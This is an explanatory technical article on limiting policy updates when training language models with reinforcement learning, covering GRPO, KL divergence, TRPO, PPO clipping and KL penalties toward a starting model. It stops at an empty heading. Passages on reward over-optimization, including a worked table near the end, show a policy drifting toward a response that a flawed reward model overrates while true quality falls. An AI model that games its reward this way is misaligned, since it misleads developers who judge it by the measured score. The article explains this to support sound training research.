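# Limiting Policy Updates in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models

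## How reinforcement learning changes a language model

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring its behavior and making high-scoring behavior more likely. The score comes from a person or a program, and for a language model the behavior is text. Developers apply the method during post-training, after the model has learned the patterns of a very large body of writing. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists three kinds of post-training: fine-tuning on example answers, fine-tuning on human preferences, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program can check the result. Preference fine-tuning often uses reinforcement learning too. In both settings, training changes the probabilities of the words a model writes, and changes that are too large or affect the wrong words can ruin the model. Much research therefore concerns how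 to limit these changes.

### Tokens, policy and reward

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far (the context), the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. To write a response, sampling software draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the context and repeats the process until it draws an end marker.

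The policy, written π, is the language model seen as this rule, which gives each possible next token a probability. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the text before it:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Multiplying the probabilities of many tokens gives a tiny number. A response of 1,000 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability below $10^{-45}$, so researchers add the logarithms of the token probabilities instead.

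A reward is a number that scores the response. It may come from a reward model, a second network that developers train on people's comparisons of answers to use in place of human judges, or from a checker, a program that tests whether the answer is right. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave a response 1 if its final answer matched the known answer and 0 otherwise. Checkers are harder to exploit than reward models, but they work only where a program can recognize a right answer.

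Training needs one more quantity, because a reward of 1 means little on a prompt that the model nearly always gets right. The advantage is how much better a response or token did than expected, and its sign determines whether training raises or lowers the probability. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm from 2017, estimates the expected reward with an additional network, typically about as large as the policy itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper alternative, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of responses to the same prompt and scores each against the others:

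$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$ and std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose a group has eight responses and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so a correct response gets an advantage of about 1.73 and a wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are right, or all wrong, every reward equals the mean and the prompt teaches nothing.

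In GRPO's usual form, every token in a response receives the same advantage. If a wrong solution has nine good steps and one mistaken step, and its advantage is −0.58, the tokens in the good steps receive −0.58 too.

### One gradient update

After scoring a batch of responses, the training software computes a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the model's weights θ would most increase the advantage-weighted log-probability of the sampled tokens. It then moves the weights a short way in that direction:

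$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \sum_t A_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The learning rate η sets the length of the step. *DeepSeekMath* used one millionth.

Suppose a model has a three-word vocabulary and, in some context, gives "so" a probability of 0.6, "but" 0.3 and "if" 0.1. Suppose also that training adjusts the three logits directly. If the sampler drew "so" with advantage $A$, the update changes the logits by $\eta A$ times (0.4, −0.3, −0.1). A positive advantage therefore raises the probability of "so" and lowers the other two, and a negative advantage does the reverse.

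How far the sampled token moves depends on where it started. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) derives the change in its probability, to first order, as

$$\Delta\pi(y) \approx \eta A\, \pi(y) \sum_j \left(\mathbb{1}_{j=y} - \pi(j)\right)^2$$

where the indicator is 1 for the sampled token and 0 for the rest. For "so" this gives 0.156 $\eta A$. Had the sampler drawn "if", that token would have gained 0.126 $\eta A$, a similar amount. Relative to its starting probability, though, "if" would have grown almost five times as fast as "so". Any method that watches relative change will react much more often to rare tokens.

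### Why contexts never sampled change too

A language model uses the same weights to compute its probabilities in every context, so an update meant to change one probability also changes others. If the model instead stored its probabilities in a table with one row per context, training could edit one row without changing the rest.

Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, makes this precise by splitting the model in two. Most of the network turns a context $c$ into a list of numbers, the feature vector $\phi(c)$, and a final matrix turns that vector into logits. Suppose the software updates only the final matrix, after sampling token $y$ in context $c$. The logits in some other context $c'$ then change by

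$$\Delta z(c') = \eta A \,\langle \phi(c), \phi(c')\rangle \,\big(e_y - \pi(\cdot \mid c)\big)$$

where $e_y$ is a vector with 1 at the sampled token and 0 elsewhere. This is the same push that the sampled context received, scaled by the inner product of the two feature vectors. Only if those vectors are perpendicular does $c'$ stay as it was, and they seldom are. Tomihari measured their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones, and found averages of 0.61 in the model Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B. Updating the rest of the network adds a further term, which depends on how the features themselves respond to the weights.

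The same reasoning covers whole responses. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, analyzed how learning from one example alters predictions on others, and Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, carried the analysis over to RLVR. For a small learning rate, an update on response $y$ to problem $x$ changes the log-probability of another response $y'$ to another problem $x'$ by roughly

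$$\eta\, A(x,y)\, \big\langle \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x),\ \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x') \big\rangle$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, rewarding $y$ also helps $y'$. If they point in opposing directions, rewarding $y$ hurts $y'$.

Training would be nearly useless without this spillover. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single mathematics problem, repeated to fill each batch, and its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. They attribute a large part of the gains in such runs to the model learning to present its answers in the expected format, but the updates still changed its responses to prompts it had never trained on.

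Spillover can also do damage. Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, define negative interference between two prompts as a small update that raises the chance of success on one tending to lower it on the other. Something similar happens between responses to a single prompt. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, sampled eight responses per question and, for each question with both right and wrong responses, made one GRPO update from the original weights. Some correct responses barely gained probability, and others lost it. The worst cases were questions whose wrong responses were almost right, because penalizing those responses also penalized steps they shared with the correct ones. Setting the negative advantages to zero mostly fixed this, but a model trained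 that way scored 1.3% lower on average than one trained with ordinary GRPO, so the penalties evidently help as well.

*The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) looked for interference by comparing the gradients of correct and incorrect responses, with negative cosine similarity as the sign of a conflict. It found little, either within a prompt or across a batch. However, it compared whole responses, and averaging over hundreds of tokens can hide conflicts between individual tokens. An update made for one output also affects others because they share the same weights, but how often this causes harm remains unsettled.

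### Measuring a change

Suppose that several updates move the toy distribution from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to (0.7, 0.25, 0.05).

| Token | Old probability | New probability | Importance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| so | 0.60 | 0.70 | 1.17 |
| but | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| if | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

The importance ratio is a token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the rollout policy, the version of the model that generated the responses being used for training. The rollout policy is also called the "behavior policy". "Old policy" can mean a copy of it whose probabilities the training software has recomputed. The ratio is specific to each token, while the remaining measures describe the whole distribution.

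Total variation distance is the amount of probability that must be moved to turn one distribution into another. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, which here is (0.1 + 0.05 + 0.05) / 2 = 0.1. Its maximum is 1. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses an equivalent form, half the average of |ratio − 1| over tokens drawn from the old distribution.

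The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average log ratio of the two sets of probabilities, and its value depends on which distribution supplies the average:

$$\text{KL}(\text{new} \,\|\, \text{old}) = 0.7 \ln\tfrac{0.7}{0.6} + 0.25 \ln\tfrac{0.25}{0.3} + 0.05 \ln\tfrac{0.05}{0.1} \approx 0.028$$

$$\text{KL}(\text{old} \,\|\, \text{new}) = 0.6 \ln\tfrac{0.6}{0.7} + 0.3 \ln\tfrac{0.3}{0.25} + 0.1 \ln\tfrac{0.1}{0.05} \approx 0.032$$

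KL divergence is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms. The two directions give nearly the same value in this example because the change is small. But if the new policy drove the probability of "if" toward zero, KL(old‖new) would grow without bound, while KL(new‖old) would stay finite. The KL divergence in either direction also limits the total variation distance, because the square of that distance is at most half the KL divergence (Pinsker's inequality). In the example, the squared distance is 0.01 and half the KL divergence is 0.014.

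Entropy measures how spread out a single distribution is. It equals minus the sum of each probability times its logarithm. Here it falls from 0.90 to 0.75 nats. A steady fall during training means the model is concentrating probability on fewer continuations.

### On-policy and off-policy training

Training is on-policy when the responses come from the policy that the software is updating. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) calls training fully on-policy if the software uses each batch of responses for exactly one update. Generating responses takes a lot of compute, so engineers often split a batch into parts and update after each. From the second update on, the responses come from an earlier version of the policy, so training is off-policy. Qi and colleagues point out that training can also become off-policy because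 sampling software and training software can compute different probabilities from identical weights.

Importance ratios partly correct for the gap between the current policy and the rollout policy by giving more weight to tokens that the current policy would write more often. The correction becomes less reliable as the policies move apart, because a few tokens with very large ratios start to dominate and the weighting "becomes high-variance" (*Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic*, 2026). This problem motivates the use of a trust region, the set of policies close enough to the rollout policy for its data to remain a reliable guide to improvement. PPO approximates a trust region by clipping, which removes a token's learning signal once its ratio has left a set interval in the direction the update would push it.

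Clipping can be switched on without having any effect, as *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) points out, because every ratio is 1 when the current and old probabilities are identical. *DeepSeekMath* made only one update per batch, so its clipping rule can have had little, if any, effect. Its updates were therefore limited mainly by a KL penalty. This penalty is the KL divergence between the trained policy and a reference policy, multiplied by a coefficient β (0.04 in that run). The reference policy is a fixed or slowly changing copy of the model.

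### What the limits should prevent, and which changes count as local

Collapse is a fall in reward from which a training run does not recover. Zhang and colleagues produced a collapse by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must write an arithmetic expression equal to a target number. They used no KL penalty and made only one update per batch, so every update used fresh data. The reward improved at first but still collapsed, and the model drifted far from its starting point.

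In reward over-optimization, the measured reward keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure falls. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) gives this as a reason for the KL penalty, because without it a model may drift toward unnatural or poor text that the reward model scores highly. Forgetting is the loss of abilities the model had before. Nguyen and colleagues saw a form of it when training a model on mathematics. Accuracy on a single attempt rose, but after about 300 steps the model was less likely than before training to find at least one correct answer in 256 attempts.

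Researchers try to avoid these dangers by keeping changes "local", which can mean three things. It can mean a small step from the rollout policy, which trust regions and clipping are meant to ensure. It can mean a small total distance from the starting model, which a KL penalty controls when the reference policy stays fixed. Or it can mean a change confined to few tokens, which a minimum-edit constraint is meant to achieve by requiring that a wrong response be corrected with as few token changes as possible.

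Many small updates can add up to a large change, because each batch's update is measured from the policy at the start of that batch. For example, if each batch can multiply a token's probability by at most 1.2, that probability can still rise from 0.001 to above 0.5 in 35 batches. The same total distance can also come from small changes to many tokens or large changes to a few. In a 1,000-token response, a shift of 0.028 nats at every position adds up to 28 nats. Raising the probability of one token from 6% to nearly 100% at each of ten positions, with the other 990 unchanged, gives about the same total.

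Ordinary training is closer to the concentrated pattern, in which most of the change falls on a small share of tokens. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba used a symmetric measure related to the KL divergence to compare Qwen2.5-32B's next-token distributions before and after reinforcement learning, at each position in the trained models' responses. With DAPO, a variant of GRPO that has no KL penalty and a looser upper clipping bound, the distribution was almost unchanged at more than 83% of positions. With a more tightly constrained GRPO recipe, this was true of more than 98%. Neither recipe explicitly limited how many tokens could change. Fine-tuning the same model on example answers changed a much larger share of positions.

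## 2002 to 2017: trust regions and clipping

Trust regions and clipping come from research on games and simulated robots, where a policy chooses an action in each state. For a language model, the state is the context and the action is the next token. Researchers wanted to improve a policy as much as possible with each batch of data, but a batch covers only the states that the policy reached while collecting it.

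### Why old data misleads after a large step

Suppose a reply has two sentences, and the model ends each one with a full stop or an exclamation mark. The reward is 0.5 for no exclamation marks, 1 for one and 0 for two. The rollout policy ends each sentence with an exclamation mark with probability 0.1, so its expected reward is 0.585. Each sentence usually ends with a full stop, and when it does, ending the other with an exclamation mark raises the reward from 0.5 to 1. In the old data, exclamation marks therefore have a higher average reward than full stops in both places.

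If training raises the probability $p$ of an exclamation mark equally in both places, a prediction that assumes contexts will still occur in their old proportions gives an expected reward of $0.515 + 0.7p$. The true expected reward is $0.5 + p - 1.5p^2$.

| $p$ | Predicted reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.585 | 0.585 |
| 0.20 | 0.655 | 0.640 |
| 0.33 | 0.748 | 0.667 |
| 0.50 | 0.865 | 0.625 |
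| 1.00 | 1.215 | 0 |

At $p = 1$ the predicted reward is above the highest possible reward, while the true reward is zero. The old policy reached the second position with an exclamation mark in the first only 10% of the time, while the new policy always does. The error is 1.5 times the square of the change in $p$, so a step one tenth as long makes the error one hundredth as large.

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved an exact formula for the difference between two policies. Apart from a normalizing factor, it is

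$$J(\pi) - J(\pi_{\text{old}}) = \sum_s \rho_{\pi}(s) \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, A_{\text{old}}(s,a)$$

Here $J$ is the expected total reward, with a reward $t$ steps ahead multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is a discount factor below 1. $\rho_\pi(s)$ is the expected number of visits to state $s$ under the new policy, discounted in the same way. $A_{\text{old}}(s,a)$ is the advantage of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the old policy.

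The proof adds up the advantages along a path that the new policy takes. Each advantage equals the immediate reward, plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the value of the current one. The values in the middle cancel, leaving the reward that the new policy collected minus the reward that the old policy would have expected from the start. In the example with $p = 1$ and no discounting, the first exclamation mark has an advantage of 0.315, because the old policy would average 0.9 from there, compared with 0.585 at the start. The second has an advantage of −0.9. They sum to −0.585, which is the change in average reward.

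The formula needs the new policy's visits, and measuring those would mean generating fresh responses for every candidate policy. Substituting the old policy's visits gives the surrogate objective:

$$L(\pi) = J(\pi_{\text{old}}) + \sum_s \rho_{\text{old}}(s) \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, A_{\text{old}}(s,a)$$

Software can estimate the surrogate objective from old data by multiplying each sampled action's advantage by its importance ratio. At the old policy, the surrogate has the same value and gradient as the true objective, so a small enough step that improves one also improves the other. The surrogate is the "predicted reward" in the table.

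### A bound on the error

Kakade and Langford derived an update size that guarantees improvement for mixtures, in which the new policy follows some candidate policy with probability α at each step and the old policy otherwise. Let $\bar{A}$ be the candidate's average advantage in the states that the old policy visits, and $R$ the largest possible reward. They proved that $\alpha = (1-\gamma)\bar{A}/4R$ improves performance by at least $\bar{A}^2/8R$, on a scale where performance lies between 0 and $R$. With γ = 0.99, $R$ = 1 and $\bar{A}$ = 0.1, the mixture takes only 0.025% of its actions from the candidate. Mixtures are also awkward for neural networks, because using one means running both networks.

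Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (TRPO), extended the result to any pair of policies:

$$J(\pi) \;\geq\; L(\pi) - C \max_s \text{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big), \qquad C = \frac{4\gamma A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

$A_{\max}$ is the largest absolute advantage of any action in any state. The KL term uses the state where the two policies differ most, since the new policy might spend its time there. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ is roughly the number of future steps whose rewards matter. It is squared because an early change can alter every later state.

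The proof pairs the two policies so that they choose the same action as often as possible. If the total variation distance between them is at most α in every state, they disagree at any given step with probability at most α. The surrogate accounts for the first disagreement correctly and is wrong only from the second onward, so its error is proportional to α². In the example, the error came from replies in which both marks changed. Since α² is at most the KL divergence, the penalty can use either total variation distance or KL divergence.

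Call the right-hand side $M(\pi)$. At the old policy the KL term is zero, so $M(\pi_{\text{old}}) = J(\pi_{\text{old}})$. A policy that maximizes $M$ cannot have a lower $M$ than the old policy, and its true performance is at least its $M$. Hence

$$J(\pi_{\text{new}}) \geq M(\pi_{\text{new}}) \geq M(\pi_{\text{old}}) = J(\pi_{\text{old}})$$

Repeating the procedure gives a series of policies that never get worse, provided that the advantages are exact.

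The bound guarantees improvement only for very small policy updates. The surrogate can rise by at most $2\alpha A_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, and the penalty in its total variation form is $4\gamma A_{\max}\alpha^2/(1-\gamma)^2$, so the gain can exceed the penalty only if α is below $(1-\gamma)/2\gamma$. At γ = 0.99 that threshold is about 0.005, which means the bound cannot guarantee an improvement once an update moves more than about half a percent of the probability in any state. Language-model training usually has no discounting, and the penalty becomes infinite at γ = 1, so Qi and colleagues derived a version that depends on response length instead. The original theorem is still a common starting point, as in *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026).

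### TRPO in practice

To take useful steps, Schulman and colleagues dropped the penalty and set a limit δ on the KL divergence. They also replaced the maximum over states with an average over the sampled ones, because the maximum would impose a separate constraint for every state:

$$\text{maximize } L(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{average KL}(\pi_{\text{old}} \,\|\, \pi) \leq \delta$$

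The TRPO experiments limited the average KL divergence to δ = 0.01 throughout. Limiting the average instead of the maximum gives up the guarantee of steady improvement, although *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) later proved a bound on how much worse such a step can make the policy. The approximation looked harmless in the experiments. The version with the maximum was tractable only on a simple pole-balancing task, where it learned somewhat more slowly than the version with the average. TRPO also taught a simulated hopper and a simulated walker to move forward, which a fixed penalty coefficient failed to do.

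Each update has two stages. The first approximates the surrogate by a straight line with gradient $g$, and the KL divergence by the quadratic $\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta\theta^\top F \Delta\theta$. The Fisher information matrix $F$ gives the sensitivity of the policy's output to a change of the weights in each direction. Solving this simpler problem yields the step

$$\Delta\theta = \sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{g^\top F^{-1} g}}\; F^{-1} g$$

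which moves the weights further in directions that barely affect the output. The second stage is a line search. The software computes the actual surrogate and KL divergence after the proposed step, and shortens the step until the surrogate improves and the divergence is within the limit. Without the line search, occasional large steps caused "a catastrophic degradation of performance".

For a model with 7 billion weights, $F$ would have about $5 \times 10^{19}$ entries, far too many to store. TRPO avoids storing it by using the conjugate gradient method, which needs only products of $F$ with vectors. Each product takes about as much computation as a gradient, so ten products would account for more than 90% of the computation in each update. Schulman and colleagues computed the products on a tenth of the data, which reduced the computation for all ten to roughly that of one gradient.

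Later researchers criticized TRPO's efficiency. *Simple Policy Optimization* (2024) calls it "highly inefficient" for large problems, and Sun (2023), in *Trust-Region-Free Policy Optimization for Stochastic Policies*, blames the many conjugate gradient steps and the large number of fresh samples. The largest network in the TRPO experiments had 33,500 weights, so the low overhead there is weak evidence about models with billions. The line search also runs the model over the data again for every step length it tries, and TRPO makes only one update per batch. This is a serious drawback for language models, even if the matrix products are manageable, because generating responses takes a lot of compute.

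### PPO's clipped objective

Proximal Policy Optimization was meant to keep TRPO's reliability while using only ordinary gradients and making several passes over each batch. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, also objected that TRPO does not work with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, or with a policy that shares weights with the network estimating expected reward. Their main proposal removes the constraint and changes the objective:

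$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(r_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(r_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big)\Big]$$

Here $r_t$ is the importance ratio (not the reward), and the clip function replaces a ratio outside the interval with the nearest endpoint. With ε = 0.2, the interval runs from 0.8 to 1.2, so a token with a probability of 0.30 under the rollout policy can move between 0.24 and 0.36 before clipping has any effect.

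| Advantage | New probability | Ratio | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Minimum | Effect of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1, ratio inside | 0.33 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | raises the probability |
| +1, ratio outside | 0.39 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | none |
| +1, ratio outside | 0.21 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | raises the probability |
| −1, ratio inside | 0.27 | 0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 | lowers the probability |
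| −1, ratio outside | 0.21 | 0.7 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 | none |
| −1, ratio outside | 0.39 | 1.3 | −1.3 | −1.2 | −1.3 | lowers the probability |

Inside the interval, the objective is the ordinary surrogate. Outside it, the gradient is zero only if the token's probability has moved in the direction its advantage favors. This happens when a token with a positive advantage has risen above 1.2 times its old probability, or one with a negative advantage has fallen below 0.8 times its old probability, because the minimum then selects a constant term.

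But a token can also move the wrong way, because updates for other tokens change the same weights. A good token's ratio may drop to 0.7, for instance. The minimum then selects the unclipped term, whose gradient raises the token's probability again. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019) tested clipping without the minimum, which removes this correction, and found that it performed extremely badly.

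Taking the minimum also makes the clipped objective a lower bound on the surrogate. This bound is weaker than TRPO's guarantee because the surrogate can be far above the true reward.

### The adaptive penalty and the comparison

PPO's second version keeps the unclipped surrogate and subtracts β times the KL divergence between the old and new policies. After each policy update, the algorithm halves β if the measured divergence is below a target value divided by 1.5, and doubles β if the divergence is above 1.5 times the target. With a target of 0.01, a measured divergence of 0.02 would double β for the next batch. Unlike the penalty in *DeepSeekMath*, this penalty is measured from the policy that generated the latest rollouts.

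Schulman, Wolski and colleagues compared the options on seven simulated robot tasks, with three runs per task and small networks of two 64-unit layers. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result on each task got 1.

| Limit | Settings | Average scores |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | −0.39 |
| Clipping | ε = 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.76, 0.82, 0.70 |
| Adaptive KL penalty | target = 0.003, 0.01, 0.03 | 0.68, 0.74, 0.71 |
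| Fixed KL penalty | β = 0.3, 1, 3, 10 | 0.62, 0.71, 0.72, 0.69 |

Having a limit mattered much more than the choice of limit. The unlimited version scored below zero because on one task it ended up far worse than a random policy. Clipping had the best score, but at ε = 0.3 it did worse than the best setting of either penalty. Each setting had 21 runs and no reported error margins, so the differences between the limits are only suggestive.

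### Clipping does not bound the ratio

These scores do not show that clipping keeps the policy in a trust region. Before the first update on a batch, every ratio is 1, and the clipped and unclipped objectives have the same gradient. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, point out that clipping therefore has no effect on the first step, however large it is. If that step raises a token's ratio from 1 to 2, clipping sets the token's gradient to zero but does not move the ratio back. Lian (2025), in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, similarly notes that the objective is flat beyond the clipping interval, so a policy far outside the interval can have the same objective value as one at its edge.

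Later steps can make matters worse. Wang, He and colleagues considered a ratio $r_t$ that clipping has already cut off. Its own term contributes no gradient, but the update still follows the gradient of the whole objective, which includes all the other samples. For a small step, the ratio changes in proportion to

$$\big\langle \nabla_\theta L^{\text{CLIP}},\ \nabla_\theta r_t \big\rangle$$

If this inner product has the same sign as the advantage, the ratio moves further out of the interval. This is likely when samples have similar gradients. Momentum, which carries over part of earlier updates, can also move the ratio further out. The signs matched for 25% to 45% of samples, depending on the task. With ε = 0.2, the largest ratios exceeded 4 on almost every task.

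Even a strict limit on the ratio would not limit the KL divergence, because the ratio is computed only for the sampled token. Suppose the old probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the sampler drew the first token. An update could leave that token at 0.6 and move the other two to 0.4 and 0. The sampled ratio is then 1, but KL(old‖new) is infinite. The total variation distance is only 0.1, so the infinite value exaggerates the change here. But swapping the probabilities of two unsampled tokens can move much more probability and still leave the ratio at 1.

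In practice, PPO's steps were more moderate than these arguments might suggest. Engstrom and colleagues compared successive policies while training a simulated humanoid. The largest ratios repeatedly exceeded PPO's limit, but the average KL divergence stayed under control in well-tuned runs. How the divergence changed during training also depended on implementation details unrelated to clipping. It peaked halfway through training and then fell in the standard PPO software, but kept rising in a stripped-down version with the same clipping rule.

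Those details included rescaling the rewards, a particular way of setting the initial weights and a gradually falling learning rate. To measure their effect, Engstrom and colleagues added them to TRPO and removed them from PPO, training at least 80 agents for each score. They also tested PPO without clipping, with whichever combination of these details worked best.

| Method | Walker | Hopper | Humanoid |
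|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the extra details | 3292 | 2513 | 806 |
| PPO without them | 2735 | 2142 | 674 |
| TRPO with them | 3050 | 2466 | 1030 |
| TRPO without them | 2791 | 2043 | 586 |
| PPO without clipping | 2867 | 2371 | 831 |

The extra details accounted for most of PPO's lead over TRPO. When TRPO used them too, it came close to PPO on two tasks and beat it on the third. PPO without clipping did about as well as normal PPO on the hopper and the humanoid, but clearly worse on the walker.

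PPO without a limit scored −0.39 in 2017, but the 2020 runs without clipping succeeded under different settings. The 2017 comparison tuned the limits and held the other settings fixed. In the 2020 experiments, the best learning rates without clipping were four to eight times smaller than those for normal PPO, and the software also capped the size of the gradient. The smaller learning rates and the gradient cap both restrict how far an update can go, so these runs are better evidence that clipping can be replaced than that limits are unnecessary.

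Wang, He and colleagues disagree that clipping matters so little, arguing that it has an "essential effect" on stability even though it does not strictly confine the policy. They proposed two changes. One reverses the slope of the objective outside the interval, so that the gradient pushes the ratio back. The other clips when the KL divergence in a state passes a threshold, instead of when the ratio leaves the interval. Their final method, Truly PPO, combines the two ideas by adding a KL penalty beyond the threshold, and it outperformed the original PPO on their benchmarks.

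Ordinary clipping nevertheless became the standard for language models. Their large vocabularies create another problem, because a test based on probability ratios treats rare and common tokens very differently.

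## 2017 to 2024: a penalty for leaving the starting model

TRPO and PPO limit each batch's update, but not the total distance that a policy moves during training. That distance matters little for a simulated robot, whose policy usually starts from random weights. A language model starts with abilities worth keeping, and its reward often only approximates what people want, so developers add a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model.

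### From melodies to InstructGPT

Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, applied such a penalty to a network that had learned to write melodies by predicting the next note. Its melodies wandered, so they rewarded it for following rules of music theory. They did not trust those rules to capture everything that makes a melody pleasant, and they noted that reinforcement learning in earlier work had overwritten what networks had learned from data. They therefore kept a fixed copy $p$ of the original network and maximized

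$$\frac{1}{c}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(y)] - \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p)$$

The constant $c$ plays the role of β, so a larger value puts more weight on staying close to the original network. At each note, the penalty adds log $p$ − log π to the reward. The log $p$ term favors notes that were likely under the original network. The −log π term favors variety, and without it the best policy would always choose the same note in a given context. Listeners rated the new melodies as significantly more pleasing than those of the original network.

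*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) combined the penalty with a learned reward. The starting model ρ wrote four responses to each prompt, a reward model learned from people's judgments of them, and PPO then trained a copy of the starting model on the modified reward

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

The last term, averaged over the policy's own responses, is β times KL(π‖ρ). The reward model learned mainly from text that the starting model wrote, so its scores are least reliable for text that the starting model would rarely write. The penalty discourages the policy from writing such text. As an example of what can happen without the penalty, *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) cites work from 2020 in which optimizing a learned reward eventually led a language model to write nonsense.

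*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced the InstructGPT models, tested a range of penalty coefficients (β). The best values were around 0.01 to 0.02. People gave poor ratings to models trained with no penalty or with β = 2. The model with no penalty was rated poorly even though its training also mixed in ordinary text from pretraining, which is another way to preserve a model's abilities.

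### The policy that the penalty favors

The best policy under a KL penalty has a simple formula. For a single prompt, define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms gives $r(y) = \beta \log \pi^*(y) - \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) + \beta \log Z$. Substituting this for the reward in the penalized objective cancels the reference policy and leaves

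$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r(y)] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

$Z$ does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions match. The objective is therefore highest at π = π\*. Jaques and colleagues derived a rule of the same form for choosing single notes.

The formula implies that two responses with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities from the reference policy, and that a response with zero probability under that policy stays at zero, whatever its reward.

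Tomasz Korbak and two colleagues pointed out in 2022 that this is Bayesian inference, an argument that also forms a chapter of *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024). The reference policy is the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ is the likelihood, or the evidence that a response is good, and π\* is the posterior. Errors in the reward therefore carry over to the posterior. Training is variational inference, which searches the distributions the network can represent for the one closest to the posterior. On this view, the penalty is part of the objective. Without it, the best policy would put all its probability on the highest-scoring response, even if many others were almost as good.

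Suppose the reference policy gives a good answer (reward 1) with probability 0.3 and a bad one (reward 0) with probability 0.7. At β = 0.5, the good answer has weight 0.3 × e² ≈ 2.22 and the bad one 0.7, so the good answer's probability rises to 2.22/2.92, or 0.76. At β = 0.1, its weight is 0.3 × e¹⁰ ≈ 6,608, and its probability rises above 0.999. The KL divergence from the reference policy is 0.45 nats at β = 0.5 and 1.20 nats at β = 0.1. A policy that always gave the good answer would have a KL divergence of ln(1/0.3), also about 1.20 nats.

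Now suppose the reward model mistakenly gives a reward of 2 to a third, worthless response. The reference policy writes this response with probability 0.0001, taken from the bad answer's share. A policy's average true reward is then the probability that it writes the good answer.

| β | Good answer | Overrated response | Measured reward | True reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
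| No training | 0.300 | 0.0001 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.538 | 0.0005 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.759 | 0.002 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.939 | 0.046 | 1.03 | 0.94 | 1.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.120 | 0.880 | 1.88 | 0.12 | 7.88 |

As the penalty weakens, the true reward peaks and then drops below its starting value, but the measured reward keeps rising, so a developer who saw only the measured reward would not notice the drop. The overrated response overtakes the good answer at β = 0.125.

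### Measuring over-optimization

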